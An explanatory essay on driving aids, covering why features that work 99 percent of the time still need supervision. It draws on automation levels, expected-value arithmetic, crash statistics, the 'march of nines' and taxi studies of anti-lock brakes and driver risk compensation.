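# Why driver-assistance features that work 99 percent of the time still demand attention, and features that work every time are forgotten

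## What does it mean for a driving aid to work 99 percent of the time?

A driver-assistance feature warns the driver, intervenes in an emergency, or does part of the steering, braking or accelerating while the driver stays responsible. Drivers keep an eye on some of these features at every junction and use others for years without thinking about them. The difference depends partly on how often a feature fails, but also on how much harm a failure does, whether any warning comes first, and what the driver can still do by then.

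In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the engineer Phil Koopman imagines a car whose maker advertises that it stops by itself at stop signs. If the car stops at only half the signs, he expects its driver to distrust it, be ready to brake at every sign, and perhaps switch the feature off. If it has stopped at 999 signs in a row, he finds it hard to believe that anyone would brake quickly when it doesn't slow down for the thousandth.

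Power steering has worked reliably for even longer, and drivers pay it even less attention, yet nobody calls them careless. Unlike them, a driver who stops thinking about an aid that works 99 percent of the time is in danger, even if it has always worked for that driver.

A fatal crash in New Jersey superficially resembles Koopman's example. On July 6, 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township and hit a left-turning Honda Civic, killing the Civic's 82-year-old driver. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a filing in which Tesla told the federal regulator that the car's driver-assistance system was "Verified Engaged". His headline lists the system as "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot", which covers two different products. The crash was still under investigation in September 2026, so it is too early to say that a long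 period of good performance had made the Tesla's driver less attentive.

### Four kinds of aid

Driving aids fall into four kinds, and a single car can have all of them, as the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E does. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, documented that model's equipment in unusual detail when it examined two crashes of the model in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

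The simplest driving aids are warnings. Ford's forward collision warning shows a message and sounds a chime when it detects a hazard ahead. Other aids intervene in emergencies. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the driver has not responded adequately to a hazard, or adds force when the driver is braking too gently. Some features control speed or steering continuously. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and following distance, and lane centering keeps the car in the middle of its lane. Some systems control both speed and steering, such as Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways.

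Power steering belongs to none of these groups, since it only adds force to a turn that the driver is already making.

The most important distinction for a driver's attention is between aids that act briefly and aids that act continuously. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard known as J3016, excludes warnings and momentary interventions from "driving automation" because they do not change the driver's role. If a collision warning fails to sound, an attentive driver is no worse off than in a car without one. But a driver whose car has kept its distance from the car ahead for an hour has handed over that job, and when the feature fails she has to notice and take it back.

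### Who watches and who acts

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers continuous control of speed or steering, but not both. Levels 2, 3 and 4 divide the work between person and machine in different ways. Level 5 is like Level 4 but without limits on where and when the system can drive.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system fails or reaches its limits |
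|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, all the time | The driver, unprompted |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | The driver, when the system asks or the car has plainly broken |
| 4, driverless operation | The system | The system, which reaches a safe stop by itself |

A Level 2 system is not required to warn the driver when it needs help. A Level 3 system must alert the driver in good time, and SAE International expects it to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. The driver need not keep watch but must be "receptive", which the standard illustrates with a fire alarm that people notice without having monitored it. Under this scheme, a Level 3 driver may read but may not sleep.

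A feature's level defines who is responsible for catching a failure, and doesn't measure the feature's quality or how often it fails. Manufacturers assign levels according to what they intend the feature to do, and SAE International states that no set of tests could conclusively verify the assignment. A Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep is still responsible for taking over, just as a Level 2 driver who looks away is still responsible for watching. Koopman points out that an advanced Level 2 car may be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi, and remain at Level 2 because its maker says that a human is responsible.

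### Ninety-nine percent of what?

Reliability is the share of occasions on which a feature does what it should, and the figure means nothing until someone names the occasion. Suppose a commuter makes two trips a day on 300 days a year. Each trip covers 10 miles in half an hour and passes five stop signs. Over a year that makes 600 trips, 6,000 miles, 300 hours and 3,000 stop signs. Four manufacturers could each promise this commuter "99 percent", meaning one failure in every hundred occasions, and deliver these cars:

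| The feature works on 99 percent of | Occasions a year | Failures a year | One failure every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 6,000 | 60 | 5 driving days |
| Stop signs | 3,000 | 30 | 10 driving days |
| Trips | 600 | 6 | 50 driving days |
| Hours | 300 | 3 | 100 driving days |

The worst of the four fails twenty times as often as the best.

If a car stops at each sign with probability *p*, and a trip has *n* signs, the chance of a trip without a miss is *pⁿ*. For the commuter's five signs, that is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, so a car that handles 99 percent of stop signs handles only about 95 percent of trips. To get through 99 percent of trips, the car has to stop at about 99.8 percent of signs, or all but one in 500.

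That multiplication assumes failures are random, and they may well not be. The commuter passes ten different signs a day, each of them 300 times a year. All thirty of the year's failures could happen at one sign half hidden behind a hedge. The car would then miss that sign one day in ten and stop at the other nine signs every time. The yearly total is the same, but the driver's task is much easier, provided he works out which sign it is.

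Koopman's car, which misses one stop sign in a thousand, is 99.9 percent reliable per sign, and the commuter would see about three misses a year. A 99 percent car would almost never produce the run that Koopman describes, because its chance of handling 999 signs without a miss is about one in 23,000. A feature that fails once in a hundred signs therefore lies somewhere between his two cases. Its driver gets an unpleasant reminder about every ten driving days, and only observation can settle whether that is often enough to keep the driver ready to brake.

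A reliability figure can hide the failures that matter even when its unit is clear. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in the 2022 Ford does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, which Ford defines as one that the sensors have never registered as moving. The system could still look almost perfect when measured by the hour on a clear highway, because cars seldom stand still in a live lane, but its reliability is zero when measured only by the stationary cars it meets above 65 mph.

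### Failures, limits and takeovers

Ford's cruise control is an example of a *failure mode*, a particular way in which a feature goes wrong. This one follows from a design choice. Ford told the NTSB that at high speed and long range the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and that braking hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind. "Working" thus has two sides, braking when there is a hazard and not braking when there is none, and Ford gave up some of one to get more of the other. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a crash-avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph cut-off. (These details belong to the 2022 car and version 1.0 of BlueCruise. The NTSB was still asking Ford to change the system in new vehicles in March 2026, and later versions may behave differently.)

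SAE International reserves the term "system failure" for malfunctions and excludes passing lapses that stem from the inherent design limits of a Level 1 or 2 feature. The distinction helps engineers decide what to repair. For a driver closing on a stopped car at 70 mph, both are failures, because the driver has to brake in either case.

If a camera fault stops a lane-centering system from detecting lane markings, the system can display a fault and switch itself off. In a *silent failure*, the system neither detects the problem nor alerts the driver, so only a driver who is watching can catch it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras alone, includes software meant to recognize when fog, dust or sun glare has degraded the view and to alert the driver. NHTSA, the US car-safety regulator, has upgraded an investigation of that software after nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's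 *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a passage saying that, in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Such a late alert is not strictly a silent failure, but it leaves the driver just as little time. The investigation covers more than 3.2 million cars, and *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* lists cars up to the 2026 model year.

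*Operating limits* are the roads, speeds, weather and light for which a manufacturer designs a system. Engineers call these the operational design domain. Hands-free BlueCruise in the 2022 Ford works only on mapped highways that Ford calls Blue Zones, and only up to 80 mph. Above that speed, it switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel. Narrow limits can make a high level of automation easy to reach. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because barriers keep everything else off their track. Limits can also be hard for a driver to judge. Koopman asks, for example, how worn a lane marking has to be before a camera can no longer follow it.

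A *takeover* happens when the driver resumes steering or braking. At Level 2, drivers usually decide to do this without being prompted, as when someone using BlueCruise sees a stopped car ahead and brakes. A takeover can also follow a request, such as the visibility alert that Tesla's software should give.

To take over without a prompt, a driver has to be *monitoring*, which means watching the road and the system closely enough to notice a failure in time to correct it. Drivers can do this with glances, provided they look often enough for their speed. SAE International notes that drivers in ordinary cars sample the scene and still find time to tune the radio. In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Ford using hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed its driver. The Ford's driver had repeatedly looked away from the road, with only minimal glances back, and the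 NTSB concluded that the car's infotainment system was the distraction. The Ford's data show no braking or steering by the driver or the system before the crash. Moments earlier, a Chevrolet in the same lane had swerved around the Honda, which suggests that an attentive driver had at least a chance of avoiding it.

### Useful, unwatched, safe to ignore

When people argue about a feature that works "almost always", they are often debating three different questions: whether it is useful at all, whether drivers actually stop watching it, and whether it is safe for them to stop.

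A driving aid can be useful without being highly reliable. An automatic emergency brake that prevented only a third of rear-end crashes would be well worth having if it seldom braked for nothing, because the driver can still brake in the other cases. An aid can also be useful without improving safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) describes partial automation as a convenience feature that makes long drives easier, and finds no evidence that it makes driving safer. Koopman argues that a car that stops at most traffic lights may be more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second car knows they must always do the stopping. If he is right, making a feature more reliable can make a car more dangerous, at least over some range of reliability. His argument depends on drivers relaxing as the feature improves.

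Koopman expects drivers to learn separately how far to trust each of the car's abilities. After the car had handled 20, 50 or 100 red lights correctly, they would stop checking for red lights, but they would stay alert at stop signs if the car had fumbled those. Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for the general tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. The San Antonio crash shows that this complacency can be fatal, but a single crash can't show how common it is.

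Whether drivers *may* stop watching depends on the feature and on what happens when it fails. Under a Level 2 label they may not, but the label reflects how the manufacturer divides the driving between car and driver, and would be the same for a very good system and a very bad one. The driver's own experience is also a poor guide. A car that misses one stop sign in 500 has about a 14 percent chance of stopping at 999 in a row. For the commuter, that would be about four months without a miss, even though the car runs an average of six stop signs a year.

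## Why does a one percent failure rate leave the driver watching all the time?

Suppose a car stops by itself at 99 of every 100 stop signs and runs the other one unless the driver brakes. The driver now brakes once instead of 100 times, so the feature has taken over 99 percent of the braking.

The driver can't tell in advance which one of a hundred signs the car will miss, so she has to watch during all hundred approaches to be ready to brake. If each approach takes five seconds, she spends 500 seconds watching per hundred signs, with or without the feature.

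She also can't save effort by watching only some of the signs. If she picks half of them at random, she will miss half of the failures on average, because a failure is as likely at a sign she skips as at one she watches.

Supervising the car can be harder than driving it. At 30 mph, a car that brakes gently (at 10 feet per second squared) has to start about 97 feet before the line, while a car that brakes twice as hard can start at about 48 feet. A driver who does her own braking chooses when to begin, but a supervising driver has to notice that the car has not begun and press the pedal within about 1.1 seconds, before even hard braking comes too late. Koopman puts the best-case delay between seeing a problem and starting to respond at a fraction of a second, and notes that it can stretch to tens of seconds when a situation needs thought. The driver could brake early to be safe, but then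 she gets no benefit from the feature.

### Failures that happen only in tunnels

A lane-centering feature could fail just as often, but only in tunnels. If one of a hundred equal stretches of a long drive is a tunnel, the feature always loses the lane there and never on the other 99. It is 99 percent reliable per stretch, but the driver has to guard against this failure only in the tunnel. She takes the wheel at the entrance and switches the feature back on at the exit.

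Koopman would call the tunnel a "limitation", meaning a boundary that the driver can predict, recognize and handle comfortably. He contrasts limitations with "misbehaviors", such as a sudden swerve.

Some limitations are much less helpful. Koopman imagines a system that can read vertical traffic lights but not horizontal ones, a distinction an ordinary driver might never notice. He also objects to warnings that a feature "might not detect all traffic lights", because they don't tell the driver what to look for. A driver who takes such a warning seriously has to watch every light, just as she would if the failures were random.

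A driver whose assistance feature fails in tunnels has to learn this from the manual or from experience, and she has to be right that the feature works everywhere else.

### Weighing attention against loss

Attention has a cost, so it is fair to ask whether watching all hundred signs is worth it. Let *p* be the chance that the feature fails on a given occasion, and *L* the expected loss from a failure that nobody corrects. A driver who doesn't watch faces an expected loss of *p* × *L*. A driver who does watch prevents the harm with probability *s*, which cuts the expected loss to *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L*, but she also pays *c*, the cost of watching. Watching therefore pays when

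*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

Suppose watching one approach takes five seconds and the driver values her attention at $20 an hour, which makes *c* about $0.03. Suppose also that a watching driver prevents the harm from a miss nine times in ten, and that an uncorrected miss costs $1,000 on average, as it would if one in fifty led to a $50,000 crash and the rest did no harm. These values are all invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

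With a feature that works 99 percent of the time, watching one approach to a sign saves an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × $1,000, or $9, and costs three cents. Watching breaks even when the failure rate *p* equals *c* / (*s* × *L*), where *c* is the cost of watching, *s* is the chance that watching prevents the loss, and *L* is the loss from a failure. That rate is about one failure in 32,000 signs, or a reliability of 99.997 percent. One failure in 100 is about 300 times the break-even rate, so the driver still has reason to watch at every sign.

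The invented values could be far off without changing the conclusion. Inattention would be worthwhile at 99 percent reliability only if the average loss from a miss fell from $1,000 to about $3, or if the driver's time were worth about $6,500 an hour.

Under the rule, the driver should also watch every sign whether the feature works 99, 99.9 or 99.99 percent of the time. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a similar result for people who juggle several tasks in a flight simulator, one of them automated. In that model, the best strategy for sampling the tasks was the same however reliable the automation was. That can't be true for stop signs all the way up to 100 percent, since nobody would gain by watching a feature that never fails. But on these numbers it holds from 99 to 99.99 percent, which may be why improvements in that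 range are so disappointing for the driver, who has just as much watching to do even when failures become a hundred times rarer.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected values in much the same way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. Their criterion counts false alarms as well as misses, while the simple rule above leaves false alarms out. A nervous driver will sometimes brake when the car was about to stop anyway. If that happened on one approach in a hundred and cost a dollar in annoyance and the risk of being hit from behind, it would add a cent to the cost of watching. The break-even point would move from one failure in 32,000 to about one in 24,000, and a feature that fails once in a hundred would still need watching.

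The rule has a more serious problem when *s* is close to zero. Koopman's misbehaviors include swerves and bursts of acceleration that happen faster than an ordinary driver can counter. The rule correctly implies that watching for them is wasted effort, but that does not make the car safe to ignore. The car is unsafe whether or not anyone watches, and Koopman classes such behavior as a design defect.

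The rule also treats watching as all or nothing, which suits stop signs better than an hour of lane centering, when drivers divide their attention between the road and other things. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) simulates this with a software supervisor that moves a simulated driver's gaze between the road and a search task inside the car, according to the value it expects from each. In one run, the simulated driver looks at the road for about two seconds and then away for about as long. While the gaze is away, the expected value of the driving falls until the supervisor returns the gaze to the road. This suggests that, for a continuous feature, the rule can be applied to the next second or two of driving, with another glance at the road becoming more valuable the longer the driver has looked away. The simulation models how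 people multitask and doesn't establish that looking away for two seconds is safe.

### Why 99 percent is plenty for wipers

Automatic wipers use a sensor to detect rain and set their speed. Suppose they set the wrong speed one time in a hundred, the same failure rate as the stop-sign feature. The driver looks through a smeared windshield for a moment and taps the stalk. If that loss is ten cents, another invented value, and the other values stay the same, watching the wipers for five seconds would save 0.01 × 0.9 × $0.10, less than a tenth of a cent, and cost three cents. The wipers would have to fail about a third of the time before watching them was worth the cost.

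In practice the driver doesn't need to check on them at all, because the failure appears on the glass in front of her. (A truck's spray at 70 mph is a different matter. If such moments were common enough to push the average loss up to about $3, a 99 percent wiper would need watching after all.)

The break-even reliability therefore depends on what a failure costs. The table keeps *s* at 0.9 and the cost of watching at three cents, and changes only the loss:

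| Expected loss from an uncorrected failure | Watching stops paying below one failure in | Reliability at that point |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 3 | 69% |
| $10 | 320 | 99.7% |
| $1,000 | 32,000 | 99.997% |
| $100,000 | 3.2 million | 99.99997% |

No single percentage separates features that need watching from features that don't. Ninety-nine percent is far more than enough in the top row, slightly too low in the second, and far too low in the last two.

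We can also use the rule to work out how good a clue must be before a driver can rely on it. Suppose that foliage partly hides one stop sign in ten, and that nine-tenths of the car's misses happen at those signs. The chance of a miss is then 9 percent at a hidden sign and about one in 900 at a clear one. The driver should take extra care at the hidden signs, but at a loss of $1,000 per miss, one in 900 is still much too high for her to ignore the clear ones. She could do that only if the hidden signs accounted for all but about one in 360 of the misses. Most real clues are imperfect, unlike the one that makes the tunnel example work.

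A car can fail in many ways, and a driver watching for a missed stop sign can also notice a pedestrian the car has not detected. Whether she needs to look therefore depends on how the effort of looking compares with the sum of *p* × *s* × *L* over everything that looking would catch. If engineers made the stop-sign function perfect and left pedestrian detection unreliable, the sum would fall but she would still have to look. She can stop watching only when the sum of all the remaining risks drops below the effort of looking.

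### How often the failures come round

Take a driver who passes 20 stop signs a day, twice as many as the commuter in the earlier example, on the same 300 days a year:

| Reliability per sign | Average gap between failures | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 driving days | 60 |
| 99.9% | 50 driving days | 6 |
| 99.99% | 500 driving days | 0.6 |

These are averages, and the actual gaps between failures vary a good deal. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses of a 99 percent feature is 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*. That is 18 percent for a single day's 20 signs and 63 percent for 100 signs. More than a third of drivers would get through their first hundred signs without a miss, and some of them would no doubt conclude that the car doesn't miss signs. After 400 signs, or 20 driving days, only about 2 percent of drivers would still not have seen a miss.

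At 99.99 percent reliability, a driver has a 55 percent chance of getting through a year, and 6,000 signs, without a miss. Yet one failure in 10,000 is still about three times the break-even rate in the stop-sign example, above which watching is worth the effort. Even at the break-even rate, her car would run a sign only about once in five and a half years. So across a wide range of reliability, watching is worth the effort, but the driver's own experience gives her almost no reason to do it.

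If a manufacturer had a million such cars on the road, they would pass 20 million stop signs a day and, at 99.99 percent reliability, run 2,000 of them.

### How do human drivers compare?

People make mistakes at stop signs too, so a feature may not need to be perfect to be an improvement. The obvious comparison is the official crash record. According to *NHTSA's Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), police in the United States reported about 6.18 million crashes that year, over 3.29 trillion miles of driving. That is one crash for every 533,000 miles, one nonfatal injury crash for about every 1.96 million miles, and one fatal crash for about every 91 million miles.

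The death rate has since fallen. It was 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024, and *NHTSA's Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts it at 1.10 for 2025. *NHTSA's Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, but the full-year rate may well be higher because the first half of a year tends to be safer than the second.

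Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so an individual driver crashes more often than once every 533,000 miles. Police reports also leave out many minor collisions. The National Safety Council, a US nonprofit, includes an estimate of these and puts the 2024 total at 13.1 million crashes, more than twice the official count. It puts the number of drivers in those crashes at 23.3 million, compared with about 10.9 million in police-reported crashes. Dividing total miles driven by the number of drivers in crashes gives one crash per driver every 301,000 miles on the official count and every 141,000 miles on the council's.

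The average driver is not an ideal to aim for either. Crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30 percent of traffic deaths in 2024, so a sober driver presumably does better than average. The national totals also include cars with automatic braking and other aids, so they do not strictly measure unaided driving.

The commuter in the earlier example drives 6,000 miles a year and passes 3,000 stop signs. At the average rate, he would be in a police-reported crash about once in 50 years, and he would pass 150,000 signs in that time. A feature that works 99 percent of the time would run 1,500 of those signs. Running a sign does not always cause a crash, so the feature is not necessarily 1,500 times worse than he is.

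When the feature misses a stop sign, a crash follows only if the driver also fails to brake and another car or a pedestrian is in the way and can't avoid the collision. Human drivers also roll through stop signs without hitting anything, and crash statistics don't count those lapses. A fair comparison between the feature and human drivers must first estimate how many crashes the feature's failures would cause.

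The invented values from the stop-sign example allow a rough estimate. If one uncorrected miss in fifty leads to a crash, the 1,500 misses over 50 years would cause 30 crashes with nobody watching, and three with a driver who prevents nine in ten of them. The average driver has one police-reported crash in that time, from all causes. On these assumptions, the 99 percent feature would make driving more dangerous even with a fairly attentive driver supervising it.

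An unwatched car that missed only one sign in 3,000 would cause about one crash in the same 50 years, which could reasonably be called human-level performance. But the share of a crash that five seconds of attention prevents would still be worth about ten times the effort of watching. A car can therefore match the average driver and still not be safe to ignore.

All of this assumes that *s* stays the same while the feature improves. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023), which concerns the people who supervise self-driving cars, gives the overall failure rate as how often the automation fails multiplied by how often the supervisor fails to rescue it, or *p* × (1 − *s*) in the notation used here. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that these two rates are linked.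 They argue that human ability varies nonlinearly with the failure rate, so it becomes harder for a supervisor to keep a car safe as its automation matures.

Koopman suggests that a more reliable feature could make a car more dangerous. Suppose a car fails at one sign in 100 and its wary driver catches 95 percent of the failures. Together they miss five signs in every 10,000. If the car improves to one failure in 1,000, but the driver relaxes and catches only 40 percent, together they miss six in every 10,000. These percentages are invented too, and only experiments can show how far attention falls.

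### The march of nines

If 99 percent is not enough, engineers have to improve the feature, and the last improvements may come slowly. Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, called this a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine, 99 percent adds a second, and 99.9 percent adds a third. He said each nine takes the same amount of work as the one before.

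The same amount of work thus brings smaller and smaller gains. Going from 90 to 99 percent removes 90 failures from every 1,000 uses. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent removes nine, and going from there to 99.99 percent removes fewer than one. Karpathy also recalled taking a faultless ride in an early Waymo self-driving car in about 2014 and thinking that the technology was very close. A ride like that is weak evidence, because a car that handles 99 percent of situations has about a 60 percent chance of getting through 50 of them without a mistake.

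Progress is even slower for the driver. In the stop-sign example, going from 99 percent to the break-even point takes about two and a half more nines. The early ones prevent many failures, and probably crashes too, but she still has to keep watching.

Karpathy ran the work, so his account is worth taking seriously, but it is not a measurement. He thought his team had gone through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years, and added that he didn't know the exact number. He didn't say whether the nines refer to miles, trips or something else, and he gave no failure counts or hours of labor, so no one can check whether each nine took the same amount of work. The fourth could take twice as much work as the third and leave someone on the team with much the same impression. His recollection is a good reason to distrust an impressive demonstration, but it doesn't help much in predicting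 when a particular feature will reach 99.997 percent.

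## When may a driver stop paying attention to a feature?

A driver can stop watching a feature once watching no longer prevents enough harm to repay the effort. Any one of four conditions can bring that about:

- Failures are rare enough for the harm they do.
- The system detects its own failures and warns the driver in time to act.
- A failure leaves the driver no worse off than in a car without the feature.
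- Something other than the driver catches the failure.

Watching a feature is worthwhile when *p* × *s* × *L* > *c*, and each condition changes one part of this rule. Rare failures make *p* small. A dependable warning reduces *c*, because the driver only has to respond when it sounds. If a failure leaves her no worse off, the feature adds nothing to *L*. If a backup catches the failure, she has little of *L* left to prevent.

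A driver who can stop paying attention to a feature may still have to watch the road. Someone who has forgotten about her anti-lock brakes, for example, still has to notice the car ahead. Only conditional automation (Level 3) and driverless operation (Level 4) take over watching the road.

Partial automation has failed far too often for drivers to stop paying attention to it. Waymo's *AAA study tests the limits of driver-assist systems* reports that AAA, the American motoring association, drove five Level 2 cars for 4,000 miles in about 2020 and had a problem every eight miles on average, such as the car coming too close to a guardrail or the system switching off with little notice. At that rate, a commuter who drives 20 miles a day would have had two or three problems daily. Newer cars may well do better, but they would have to improve enormously before drivers could forget about the system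 as they do power steering.

### Features that people forget

Drivers routinely ignore all five of the features below, for different reasons.

| Feature | What it does | How it typically fails | What the driver notices | Why she need not watch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power steering | Adds force when she turns the wheel | The added force disappears | A heavy wheel, usually with a warning light | Failures are rare, and the wheel still steers the car |
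| Automatic transmission | Changes gear | It slips or sticks in one gear | A racing engine or sluggish acceleration | Failures are rare and usually leave time to pull over |
| Anti-lock brakes | Keep the wheels from locking in hard braking | A sensor fault disables them | A warning light | The ordinary brakes still work |
| Electronic stability control | Brakes individual wheels to correct a skid | A sensor fault disables it | A warning light | The car handles like one without it |
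| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes when the driver has not | It misses a hazard or brakes for nothing | Often nothing after a miss, a jolt after a false alarm | She is already watching for hazards herself |

A driver who loses power steering is somewhat worse off than if the car had never had it. A heavy modern car is hard to turn at parking speed without help, and losing that help halfway around a bend is an unpleasant surprise. She can ignore the feature mainly because it seldom fails. She also has her hands on the wheel, so she feels a failure immediately without watching for it.

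Some recent cars steer by wire, with no shaft between the steering wheel and the road wheels. If this system failed completely, the driver couldn't steer, so manufacturers install duplicate motors, sensors and power supplies. The driver can stop paying attention to the system because the duplicates take over if the original parts fail.

An automatic transmission stuck in third gear is a nuisance in town, but one that stops driving the wheels while the car is in the fast lane is dangerous. Even so, the driver would gain little by watching the transmission beforehand, because there is usually nothing to see until it fails. She relies on such failures being rare and on having enough speed left to coast to the shoulder.

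Anti-lock brakes use sensors to detect a wheel that is about to lock, then release and reapply the brake many times a second. This lets the driver keep steering while braking hard, especially on a slippery road. She doesn't have to monitor the system, but she does need to know how it feels, because if she mistakes the pulsing pedal for a fault and eases off, she keeps the system from working. In a national telephone survey, NHTSA found that drivers often misinterpreted some kinds of brake-pedal feedback, which could lead them to react dangerously. Many didn't know whether their car had anti-lock brakes.

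*A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents* (Broughton and Baughan, 2000) found some evidence that, among drivers of cars with anti-lock brakes, those who knew more about the system reported fewer accidents. Questionnaires went to 80,000 British car owners, and about 21,000 sent back usable replies. The survey can't show that the knowledge prevented accidents, since people who read about their brakes may be more careful in other ways. About one in six respondents didn't say whether their car had anti-lock brakes.

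Stability control is even easier to overlook, because it acts only when the car begins to slide away from the line the driver is steering. *Car drivers perceptions of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) and Anti-lock Braking Systems* (Vadeby, 2009) reports a 2008 postal survey of 1,000 Swedish drivers with stability control and 1,000 without, of whom 959 replied. Ninety percent of the drivers who had it knew that they did. In a Canadian telephone survey of people with 2006 to 2008 cars, the figure was 63 percent.

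Not knowing about stability control does drivers little harm, since it works just as well for them. The more worrying result from Sweden is that over 35 percent of the drivers without stability control said they had it. If any of them took wet bends faster because of that belief, they were relying on a feature their cars didn't have.

### Why emergency braking can miss hazards

Suppose a driver fails to brake in time in three dangerous situations out of every 3,000, and automatic emergency braking prevents one of the three resulting crashes. The system fails in most of the situations where she needs it, but each failure leaves her no worse off than she would be without it. She has no reason to check whether it is about to work, and she couldn't check anyway, because it does nothing until the last moment.

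She loses this benefit if relying on the brake makes her 50 percent more careless. Her lapses then rise from six to nine in every 6,000 situations. The brake keeps three of those from becoming crashes, which leaves six, as many as she had without it. In general, a brake that prevents a fraction *a* of crashes stops being a net benefit when the driver's lapses increase by a factor of 1 / (1 − *a*). That factor is 1.5 for a brake that prevents a third of crashes and 10 for one that prevents 90 percent.

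A success rate that is welcome in a backup can therefore be alarming in a system that does the driving. When AAA tested cars with Level 2 systems against a disabled vehicle, the cars hit it 66 percent of the time. An emergency brake that prevented a crash the other 34 percent of the time would help a driver who was already braking, but a driver who relied on the car to brake would crash in about two cases out of three.

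When a car brakes hard for a shadow, the driver would have been better off without the feature. Paying attention does little to help her with such false alarms, because she can't predict them. She has to depend on the manufacturer to make them rare.

Surveys suggest that drivers trust these systems, but drivers can trust a system without relying on it. AAA Foundation's *Vehicle Owners’ Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reports that at least two-thirds of surveyed owners of selected 2016 and 2017 models trusted each feature they had. AAA (2019) lists automatic emergency braking among the features, and a driver who trusts it may still brake herself.

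Blind-spot monitors are more worrying. Only 21 percent of their owners knew that the monitors can't detect vehicles passing at very high speed. Drivers don't need to know this if they still check over their shoulders, but those who change lanes whenever the warning light is off need to know exactly what the monitor misses.

### Taxi drivers with better brakes

A feature's failure leaves the driver no worse off only if she has been driving as she would without the feature. Two studies of taxi drivers suggest that some people drive differently when they have one.

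The stronger study, *Improved safety through improved technical measures* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994), tested a prediction of risk homeostasis theory. The theory holds that people accept a certain level of risk, so they drive less cautiously when their equipment is safer. The researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, then studied acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

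The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. According to Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research center, the taxis were otherwise identical, but the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster, turned more sharply in bends and kept less accurately to their lanes. They also braked extremely hard more often and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In another year of the company's accident records, the overall accident rates did not differ, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

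Random assignment makes it unlikely that reckless drivers had simply chosen the cars with better brakes. However, the results may not apply fully to private motorists, because taxi drivers have a financial reason to use better brakes to finish journeys sooner. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues (1997) filmed traffic on the way to the airport and matched 213 taxis to questionnaires that their drivers completed on arrival. According to Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. At 50 mph, the difference is about 44 feet. The two groups drove at similar speeds, possibly because the traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their speed.

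The Oslo researchers did not choose who drove which car, so the drivers with anti-lock brakes may have differed in other ways. But they measured following distances without the drivers' knowledge, which makes the result more convincing than a survey. A driver used to following at 2.2 seconds is worse off when her anti-lock brakes fail than one who never had them and stayed 2.8 seconds back.

Vadeby asked drivers to imagine two risky situations. One was tailgating a slower car in the rain to make it speed up, with and without anti-lock brakes. The other was driving at 90 km/h (56 mph) through large puddles on a badly rutted road, with and without stability control. In both situations, drivers said they were more likely to take the risk if they imagined having the system. Vadeby cautions that the answers might partly reflect people's ideas of how the systems are meant to be used.

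These changes in behavior might help explain why anti-lock brakes have disappointed their early supporters. A German study had predicted that fitting them to every car would prevent 10 to 15 percent of accidents involving injuries or heavy damage. Broughton and Baughan estimated that the brakes reduced all accidents by about 3 percent, with a range from 12 percent fewer to 7 percent more.

Anti-lock brakes may increase some kinds of crashes even if drivers don't become less careful. In American crash data that Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid reviews, the brakes cut a car's risk of running into the vehicle ahead on wet roads by 32 percent, but increased its risk of being hit from behind by 30 percent. A car that stops in a shorter distance gives the driver behind less room to stop. On dry roads, however, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23 percent more likely to run into a moving vehicle ahead,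 which fits better with their drivers following more closely or going faster.

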